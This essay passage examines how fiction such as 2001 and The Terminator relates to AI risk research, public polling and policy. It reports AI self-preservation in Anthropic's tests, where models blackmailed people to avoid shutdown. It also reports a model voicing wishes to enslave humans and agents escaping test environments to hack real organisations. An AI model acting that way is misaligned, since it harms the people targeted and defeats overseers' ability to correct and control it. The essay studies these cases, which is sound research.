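On one interpretation of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL's motive is fairly close to a risk researchers describe. Viewers dispute the motive, but in this reading HAL kills because the crew's plan to disconnect it threatens the mission. A machine with a task can have a reason to stop people who intend to interrupt it, and Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals supports this independently of the film. It is also easy to imagine a real system receiving conflicting orders, as HAL does, and having to break at least one. The film gives us no reason to expect that the result would be murder, or that a real machine would feel anything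 like guilt.

The comparison with Skynet is more controversial. Many people who warn about AI reject it because they think Skynet hates humanity. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the films contain no such hatred. In the first film, Skynet decides to exterminate humanity because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when people try to shut it down. skluug suggests that critics may be confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*, where a machine compares humanity to a plague.

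skluug is right about these lines, but they don't quite show an instrumental goal. The films never explain what Skynet wants to survive for. It might need to stay on to complete its defence mission, or it might value survival for its own sake, as many animals seem to. HAL is therefore the clearer illustration of Bostrom's idea, because it at least names a task that disconnection would interrupt.

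Other parts of *The Terminator* fail the test. skluug concedes that the time travel is unrealistic and that the war is too evenly matched, because the machines never do anything especially clever. A real superintelligence might leave humans no chance of resisting, which skluug says would make the danger "worse than Terminator". Viewers could learn from the film why a machine might attack but badly overestimate people's chances of stopping it.

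### When machines learn from the stories

Anthropic's blackmail tests are not fully independent of *2001* as evidence that HAL's mechanism could work in a real machine, because language models learn from text that includes writing about HAL.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the later training had encouraged blackmail or had left gaps where behavior learned earlier could persist. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. In their view, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in such a story would. They say it "most likely" learned to make these predictions from science fiction.

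Other accounts were less cautious. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post on X in which Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to an Ars Technica headline, Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction. But internet text also includes news stories, forum arguments and researchers' own warnings about machines that resist being switched off. If such text did teach models to blackmail people, online discussion of Bostrom's work may have contributed along with discussion of Cameron's films.

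Kutasov and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was drawing on expectations about AIs in general. The researchers also trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Some showed the AI setting healthy boundaries or coping with self-criticism, and explained why it acted as it did.

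Training on these stories and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

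These results show that stories can change how a model behaves, but not that stories caused the original problem, since a remedy can work without removing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also cut a model's misbehaviour to about zero by training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, using training data that contained no stories about AI. A more direct test would be to train one model with science fiction and another without it, then compare how often they resort to blackmail.

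Models can also start to talk like villains without further training on stories about villains. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws. One of the resulting models said that "Humans should be enslaved by AI" and that it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it. Training on flawed code was evidently enough to bring out these answers, but fiction may still have influenced them, because the model had already learned from a huge collection of text and the answers sound very much like a film villain's.

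The Next Web (2026) suggests a more sceptical interpretation of the blackmail, in which the model may simply have continued a familiar plot without having goals of its own. If so, we would expect it to be dangerous mainly in situations that resemble a story, though its threats could still harm the people who receive them. By the definition used here, however, the model has a goal if its behaviour is directed at avoiding shutdown, whether it learned that behaviour from a novel or in some other way.

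People may also bring expectations from fiction into their conversations with AI. Scientific American describes MIT Media Lab research in which users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. Someone who has learned from films to distrust AI could therefore have a conversation that seems to confirm that distrust.

The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September are harder to trace to stories of evil machines. The models weren't trying to save themselves, and Anthropic could not find a single cause in their training for the biased reasoning. Better scores on the blackmail test didn't prevent the incidents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the older Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, while every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had avoided it completely. The models that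 broke into real systems were all newer than Haiku 4.5.

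## What the public believes about the goals and dangers of AI

Researchers who warn about AI mostly worry about badly chosen goals and machines that do harm to finish a task. Many people outside the field fear AI too, but it is harder to tell what they expect to happen, because pollsters usually ask how worried people are or how likely a disaster is, and rarely why an AI system would cause one. Someone who expects Skynet and someone who expects Bostrom's paperclip machine would answer most of these questions the same way.

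### How many people expect a catastrophe

Several pollsters questioned Americans in September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic employees were in the news. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers to a question about the same danger, which the research firm Public First asked for the news organisation Politico. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey conducted about three months earlier for the magazine The Argument. In 2023, the polling company YouGov had asked a much larger sample about the end of the human race.

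| Pollster | Dates and sample | What people were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
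| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered US voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 2023, 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |

The gap between 27 and 73 per cent is probably due largely to how the questions were worded. People can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, like homeowners who buy fire insurance. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because The Argument surveyed only registered voters, before the September warnings.

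The Politico figures are easy to exaggerate. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian newspaper report, opens with the 63 per cent of Americans who see a real risk, a total of three different answers. Only 37 per cent thought the risk significant or the outcome almost certain. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent might reasonably call that moderate, given what is at stake. Kommersant also notes that AI could destroy humanity without deliberately attacking it, for example if people handed decisions to systems they couldn't control.

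Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were more fatalistic than most.

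A badly written question can also mix up different dangers. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by the American campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question's examples included developing nuclear or biological weapons and "blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes. Some of them may have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot and others of a chatbot acting against its user, and the examples may have suggested both ideas.

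### Jobs, privacy and misinformation

People agree more about everyday dangers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 69 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 per cent on children's safety online, 58 per cent on jobs, and 51 per cent on the accuracy of news and information online. People were more hopeful about medical research. When the centre asked about it in February and March, 57 per cent expected AI to help and only 16 per cent expected it to do harm.

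Other pollsters found even more concern about jobs. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and 64 per cent said AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported 70 per cent in the same month. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) adds that this was 14 points higher than a year earlier, and that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by phone.

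We can't use these surveys to rank concern about extinction against concern about jobs or privacy, because none of them covered all three with the same kind of question. A YouGov survey allows a closer comparison, though it was about technology in general. In that survey, 84 per cent of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, and only 41 per cent that a technology would end the human race. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, the most common answers were nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34 per cent) and a pandemic (26 per cent).

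Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom treat it as an urgent political issue. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI was likely to wipe out humanity but left it off that list. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. They may think extinction is a long way off, as many of the Budapest students did, or doubt that politicians can prevent it. Some may also have told the pollster something they don't really believe.

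### Whom people expect to do the harm

In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose the agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, similarly found that more people worried about humans using AI models to harm others than about the models acting on their own to harm people, though a majority worried about each.

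These answers don't separate hostility from badly set goals. An agent that hates people and an agent that floods a town to cool its computers would both be doing harm autonomously. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, has the nearest thing to a question about mistakes. Nearly 70 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. But "unintended" here means unintended by the people using AI, and the outcomes could include lost jobs or pollution as well as a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

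Eom and colleagues came closest to asking whether AI has intentions of its own when they asked whether generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42 per cent agreed at least somewhat, 33 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. People could disagree without believing that ChatGPT wants something, since a faulty printer also does things nobody told it to do. The researchers had also told everyone at the start that some AI technologies can work without human supervision, which may have encouraged people to disagree.

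Pollsters have asked more directly what AI companies want. For CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May why companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities cited medical and scientific advances or making everyday tasks easier. None of these polls included a similar list of possible motives for an AI system, though one would be easy to write.

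There are also few studies in which people explain in their own words why AI might be dangerous. The Budapest interviews and Nader and colleagues' focus groups provide some examples, but neither study counted how many people expected hostility, how many expected mistakes or badly set goals, and how many blamed the people in control.

A survey could ask, "How might AI come to harm people, and why would that happen?" Many answers would be ambiguous, so researchers would have to follow up. Someone who writes that AI will decide it doesn't need us might mean that it will despise us or that it will have no reason to take care of us. Researchers could help separate these meanings by asking whether the AI would still harm people if doing so didn't help it achieve anything.

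### Whether people think AI can feel

A machine can't hate anyone, in the ordinary sense, unless it can feel something. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults whether AI systems have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined it as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The answers predate the AI systems that people use now.

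Both groups thought it unlikely that any AI had subjective experience at the time, with a median estimate of 1 per cent among researchers and 5 per cent among the public. For 2034, the medians rose to 25 per cent among researchers and 30 per cent among the public, and for 2100 to 70 and 60 per cent. The public gave a median chance of 25 per cent that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with the researchers' 10 per cent.

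Those estimates come from people who were given a date and asked for a probability. Others were given a probability and asked for a date, and the public's median date for a 90 per cent chance was 2075, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 60 per cent by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people asked for a date couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. The public's opinion probably isn't very settled if it shifts this much with the form of the question.

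Fifty-nine per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and only 14 per cent disagreed. Forty-six per cent of the AI researchers also agreed, though the idea may sound like one from films about machines that wake up and rebel. This belief is hard to reconcile with the paperclip machine, which would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing.

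The public was also more likely than researchers to think an AI would need subjective experience to do certain jobs. Most members of the public thought so for therapists, judges and authors of complex books, while no listed task got a majority among researchers. People who hold this view might underestimate an AI they believe has no subjective experience.

People can hold a machine responsible without crediting it with much of a mind, as the studies of mind perception also found. About 65 per cent of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, but only 20 per cent thought that the systems could distinguish right from wrong. Among YouGov's respondents in the spring of 2026, only 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. Some 58 per cent thought it worse than professionals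 at making complex ones, and 56 per cent expected this to be true in ten years. These answers suggest that people worry more about poor judgement than about malice, though a malicious machine would also make unethical decisions.

Whether people believe AI has feelings could affect how they respond to its dangers. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) warns that people who wrongly think an AI is sentient might oppose attempts to align its values with ours, because they would see this as brainwashing. A misaligned AI might even persuade people that it was sentient to gain more freedom. Viewers who distrust Ava think she did much the same to Caleb. Caviola also considers the opposite mistake serious, because people who wrongly dismissed an AI's feelings could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

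### Whether it matters how people write about AI

Journalists and companies often write that AI systems "think" or "decide". Critics say this language misleads readers about what the systems are. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026, tested whether reading such language once has this effect.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers used Prolific, an online panel, to recruit people in the United States with no background in computer science or AI. Each person answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people in five groups.

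Four of the groups read neutral explanatory articles. Two read about large language models, and two read about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. Within each pair, one group read a version with anthropomorphic language and the other a version without it. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other group's version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Each of these four groups had between 162 and 191 members. The remaining group of 97 read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests.

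The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, whether AI would replace workers, how well testing can make AI safe, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers calculated 13 measures from the answers and used Bayes factors to judge the changes. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none.

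When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic language on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on the teacher measure, while the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five, including loss of control. For recommendation systems alone, the evidence favoured no effect on ten measures and was inconclusive on three.

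Readers of the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). Their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm, and on the replacement of workers overall, appeared to change little or not at all. The evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was inconclusive, even though the packet described a model that resorted to blackmail.

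The finding about society is better supported than the one about testing. People answered the same question about society before and after reading, but they answered different questions about testing, always in the same order. The later questions might have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of what people read. The other four groups answered those questions too, so comparing the Doomsday readers with them would show whether this happened.

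The researchers also asked people to describe a conversation between a human and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who read the doomsday text used more anthropomorphic language the second time. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.67, and the paper elsewhere calls a factor of 2.89 weak.

This is fairly good evidence that changing a few verbs in an article has little immediate effect. The researchers accept that years of such language might have a larger effect, and that even a small effect could matter across a large population. They also didn't ask readers what they thought an AI system wanted, so the wording could have changed readers' ideas about its goals without changing their answers.

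### Whether these beliefs come from fiction

Polls give little support to the idea that people see chatbots as villains and think of AI risk as the risk of meeting one, even though people can see a bully in a moving triangle. More Americans are worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, and in 2024 the public thought it very unlikely that any AI could feel. Readers of articles about AI systems that "think" didn't become noticeably more afraid of them. Still, a third of Americans are more worried about autonomous agents than about misuse, and nobody has asked them what goals they think the agents would have.

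To show that someone's view of AI goals comes from fiction, a researcher would need to find a belief that people are much more likely to get from stories than from anywhere else. This has become harder. Twenty years ago, someone who expected computers to break out of a laboratory and attack other organisations had probably got the idea from films, but in 2026 they could have got it from a newspaper report of the Hugging Face hack. A belief that AI will attack as soon as it becomes self-aware would be better evidence of influence from films, because researchers' arguments about AI goals don't depend on self-awareness.

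The researcher would also have to show that the story came before the belief, and that people who didn't know the story were less likely to hold the belief. Almost everyone knows something about *The Terminator*, so a comparison group may be hard to find. An experiment with two versions of a new story, differing only in the machine's motive, would avoid this problem. If people who had read about a hateful machine were more likely, months later, to mention hatred when explaining why AI might be dangerous, the story would be the likely cause. This would show that stories can influence beliefs about AI, but not where people got the beliefs they already had.

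Besides fiction, news is an obvious possible source of these beliefs. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September 2026, in which 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The non-fiction Doomsday packet also changed some opinions in under an hour. Yet Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, despite all the warnings in between.

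According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figure was 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Films that both groups have known for decades, such as *The Terminator*, do not easily explain this change. A more likely explanation is that people follow politicians they trust. In September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea.

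The political divide also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in the Politico poll, 17 per cent of people on the left and 17 per cent on the right said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

People's views of AI may also depend on their experience with chatbots. In the Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to privacy (69 and 68 per cent) and jobs (57 and 58 per cent).

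Distrust of AI companies could explain much of the fear of AI, even if fiction had no influence. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73 per cent of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. People who think a company wants power and will cut corners have reason to fear its products, whatever they believe about the products' goals. But people could also distrust the companies because they already fear AI.

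People's general outlook on technology may matter more than any of these. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, which asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer across all the countries combined, and among the leading predictors in each country. They don't claim that this optimism causes people to favour AI, but it might explain why people who watch a lot of science fiction tend to support AI.

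## Stories used to warn the public and persuade governments

Nobody knows how far fiction has shaped people's beliefs about AI, but campaigners and scientists have used it to try to change those beliefs, sometimes hoping to persuade governments. It is hard to tell whether they succeeded, because when an official watches a film and a new policy follows, the official may have wanted the policy already.

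### WarGames at the White House

In *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer can't tell the game from reality and nearly launches real missiles.

Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David the next day. There is good evidence for this, including the Reagan Library's list of films the couple watched, which is linked in The War Zone's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously*. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room. In MEL Magazine's oral history, *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls that Nancy Reagan asked at the end whether it could really happen. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, says he arranged the screening by phoning her office. The Reagans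 used to come to his parents' dinner parties, so he had a personal connection that few people with a warning for a president have.

The evidence for what happened next is weaker. According to *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot to a group of officials and members of Congress on 8 June and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing was possible. A week later, Vessey told him, "the problem is much worse than you think." Weinberg confirms that Reagan mentioned the film to members of Congress, but Vessey's famous reply comes from Kaplan's book, published more than thirty years later. WTOP presents the story as fact in an Associated Press guide to films about AI.

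Kaplan says that Reagan's question led to 15 months of memos, studies and meetings, which ended in a directive on computer security. That directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which Reagan signed on 17 September, warned that foreign spies, terrorists and criminals could break into computer systems. It gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsibility for setting security standards. Congress later passed a law to limit the agency's role.

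*WarGames* doesn't appear in the published text of the directive, but an earlier presidential directive on protecting telecommunications does. Reagan ordered programmes begun under that earlier directive to continue, so officials had been working on part of the problem before he saw the film. CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is a draft that the agency's catalogue dates to 1 September 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question. Either the question prompted officials to act quickly or they had already started. In GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors found that the directive broadly matched the recommendations of a House subcommittee, so the subcommittee was probably a source of pressure too.

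The film very likely led Reagan to ask about computer security, and his question may well have sped up the directive. We can't tell whether he would have signed something similar if he hadn't seen the film.

The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that congressional committees also watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking. The clips may have persuaded members, or members may have chosen them to illustrate bills they already supported.

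Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the Defense Department for years that outsiders could get into its computers, and according to Bankston it ignored him. Ware then advised the writers of *WarGames*, explaining that people often left their systems open so they could work from home at weekends. The film scholar David Kirby calls it the "WarGames effect" when scientists use a film to publicise a problem and the film then informs the policy debate. He compares such films to the ghost in *A Christmas Carol* who shows Scrooge a terrible future that he can still prevent.

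The directive addressed the teenager's hacking but ignored the computer's behaviour. Yet a machine that keeps playing a game even when that would start a real war is closer to what AI researchers worry about. It also has something in common with the Claude models that broke into real organisations during exercises they took for simulations. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims that the film led both superpowers to put more humans in control of their weapons, but he gives no evidence. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. That doesn't contradict Kaplan's account, which is about computer security.

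### Slaughterbots in Geneva

*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) describes the launch of *Slaughterbots*, a short film that its makers aimed at diplomats from the start. In the film, swarms of cheap drones smaller than a saucer use social media data to find and kill people who have shared a certain video. The AI researcher Stuart Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that time is running out. He presented the film at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event in Geneva in November 2017, during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. According to Common Dreams (2017), Russell and the Future of Life Institute hoped to pressure the government experts at the talks.

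We know who showed the film, where and why, and DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* reports that it had more than 2.5 million views. But the week ended with a plan for more talks, not a ban, and the institute was still campaigning four years later. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021) announces a sequel, released before another UN meeting in Geneva. None of this shows that the film changed any delegate's position. The delegates were in Geneva because their governments were already discussing the weapons.

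In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter observes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely look for it in practice. She looked for it by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events. She thinks the term "killer robots" affects media coverage of the campaign, although her surveys found no effect on the public. *Slaughterbots* may have helped in a similar way, by attracting journalists to a cause that many people would have supported anyway.

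### A scenario with readers in Washington

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of about 50 pages. In it, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, and progress then becomes too fast for people to control. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't regard the scenario *AI 2027* as fiction. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he says that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. His team spent more than six months trying to do that, and more than 100 people commented on a draft. He accepts that events are extremely unlikely to happen exactly as described. However, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author,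 rewrote the scenario several times to make it more engaging, which may lead readers to find it more probable than its authors do.

The best evidence that *AI 2027* reached the top of government is an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, in which Vice President JD Vance said, "I actually read the paper". The scenario has Vance winning the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo says this was only a guess. Some congressional staff also commented on the draft.

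In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed when one of the scenario's authors moved its date back. Marcus concludes that the United States has built its entire AI policy around a fantasy. Krishnan's annoyance shows that he knew about the scenario and took its date seriously enough to complain, but Marcus doesn't identify a decision that depended on it. Marcus also dismissed the scenario partly because he expected no human-level AI this decade. By August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told Lawfare that AI was writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company had fully automated its research.

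Even an official who reads a warning closely may not draw the intended conclusion. In a response, SE Gyges argues that people have generally taken *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. Vance's interview supports this. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China might not pause too.

Kokotajlo's team left less room for this in its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which is openly a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and each checks that the other is complying. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend.

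Kokotajlo defends this kind of writing as a way to find flaws in a plan. While preparing *AI 2027*, the team played a war game in which a participant suggested using AI to build reliable lie detectors. The team realised that rival governments could use them to check whether each other's leaders were keeping a treaty, and that a president could use them to test his staff's loyalty. After writing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China, because he thinks serious regulation at home would probably have to come first. These are good reasons for a policy adviser to write scenarios, but they don't show that reading one will persuade a politician.

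### Testing warnings on the public

Researchers can test how different warnings affect the public, though they can't test how a different film would have affected Reagan at Camp David. Tabi Ward and colleagues ran such a test with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

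People were more concerned about AI after reading any of the stories, especially one about a single victim. Readers also found the single-victim stories more vivid, and this statistically explained the difference in concern. Vividness may well be the cause, but some people may have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent. Unlike the others, it was set in a hypothetical future rather than taken from a news report, so a warning doesn't have to describe a real event to be effective. But a nerve agent is also more frightening than a biased camera, and the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the hypothetical setting. Extinction is harder to present through one victim's story, because it would affect billions of people and hasn't happened to anyone, but a novelist can invent a victim.

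A story about one person may also draw attention away from the policy it is meant to support. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a system that helps people write stories about how distant policy risks could affect their own lives. In its first study, 13 per cent of the responses that described failures involved focusing on a personal predicament instead of science funding, the policy in question.

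An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Fearful messages raised people's estimates of the risk the most. All the messages increased support for regulating AI, but hopeful ones increased it most, partly because they also made people more confident that regulation would work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

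Campaigners should therefore decide what they want people to do before choosing whether to frighten or reassure them. The results also complicate Kirby's comparison with *A Christmas Carol*. A story about a terrible future that people can still prevent combines fear with hope, yet messages that mixed the two raised less concern than fear alone and won less support for regulation than hope alone.

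The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes a first round on 28 and 29 July 2026, in which the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

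For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that catastrophic risks no longer struck people as implausible.

The hack is a plausible explanation for the change, but it wasn't the only difference between the rounds. The firm had also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a more popular one that it is dehumanising, and the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect. People in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those policies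 may not need to convince anyone of the extinction risk.

Events in Congress a few weeks later fit the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* attributes that week's surge of concern to a warning from a departing Anthropic researcher, and describes two senators' letters to OpenAI about the hack. Akshaya Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reports that a Senate hearing followed on 30 September and ended without agreement on what to do. The link between the hack and the hearing is far easier to document than any link involving *WarGames*, because the senators named the incident they were investigating.

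### Whether fiction distorts AI policy

A law article from Santa Clara University argues that decades of films about murderous machines have encouraged people to view AI negatively, and that lawmakers should take this into account before they act. It argues against pausing AI development because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, so a pause might be hard to end. By the same reasoning, a law passed during a scare could stay in force for many years after the scare ends. The article also argues that licensing could stifle innovation.

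This is partly persuasive, since laws are often hard to repeal. But the same preference for existing arrangements favours leaving AI unregulated, so it isn't a special reason to distrust new rules. The claim about films is weaker. In the surveys, people who watched more science fiction usually viewed AI more favourably. And if a lawmaker wants a licensing scheme because of the Hugging Face hack, the fact that he has also seen *The Terminator* doesn't make his argument wrong.

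Some official documents refer to fiction. In 2017 the European Parliament opened its proposals for civil law rules on robots with references to Frankenstein's monster and Karel Čapek. De Cooman and Petit (2023), in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, point out that many emerging laws on AI mention Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell fictional robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. They object that Asimov's stories are about how these laws fail. A lawmaker who cites the laws as a model probably knows them without knowing the stories. But a literary reference in a preamble may have no effect on the rules that follow it.

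The Future of Life Institute objects to the *Terminator* image of AI but promotes other fiction. Emilia Javorsky told Scientific American that people expect a powerful AI to have a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems aren't malevolent. The institute runs a competition in which teams imagine worlds with friendly AI, and supports a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a good future they haven't imagined.

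The same organisation helped make *Slaughterbots*, but this need not be inconsistent. The film's drones kill the people they are programmed to find and feel no hatred, so it can frighten viewers without suggesting that machines are malicious. The hopeful stories are harder to defend, because there is no evidence yet that they change what anyone does. They may also be hard to keep hopeful. The plot of the first contest's winning script depended on a murder, even though the script was about a town where AI serves everyone's needs equally.

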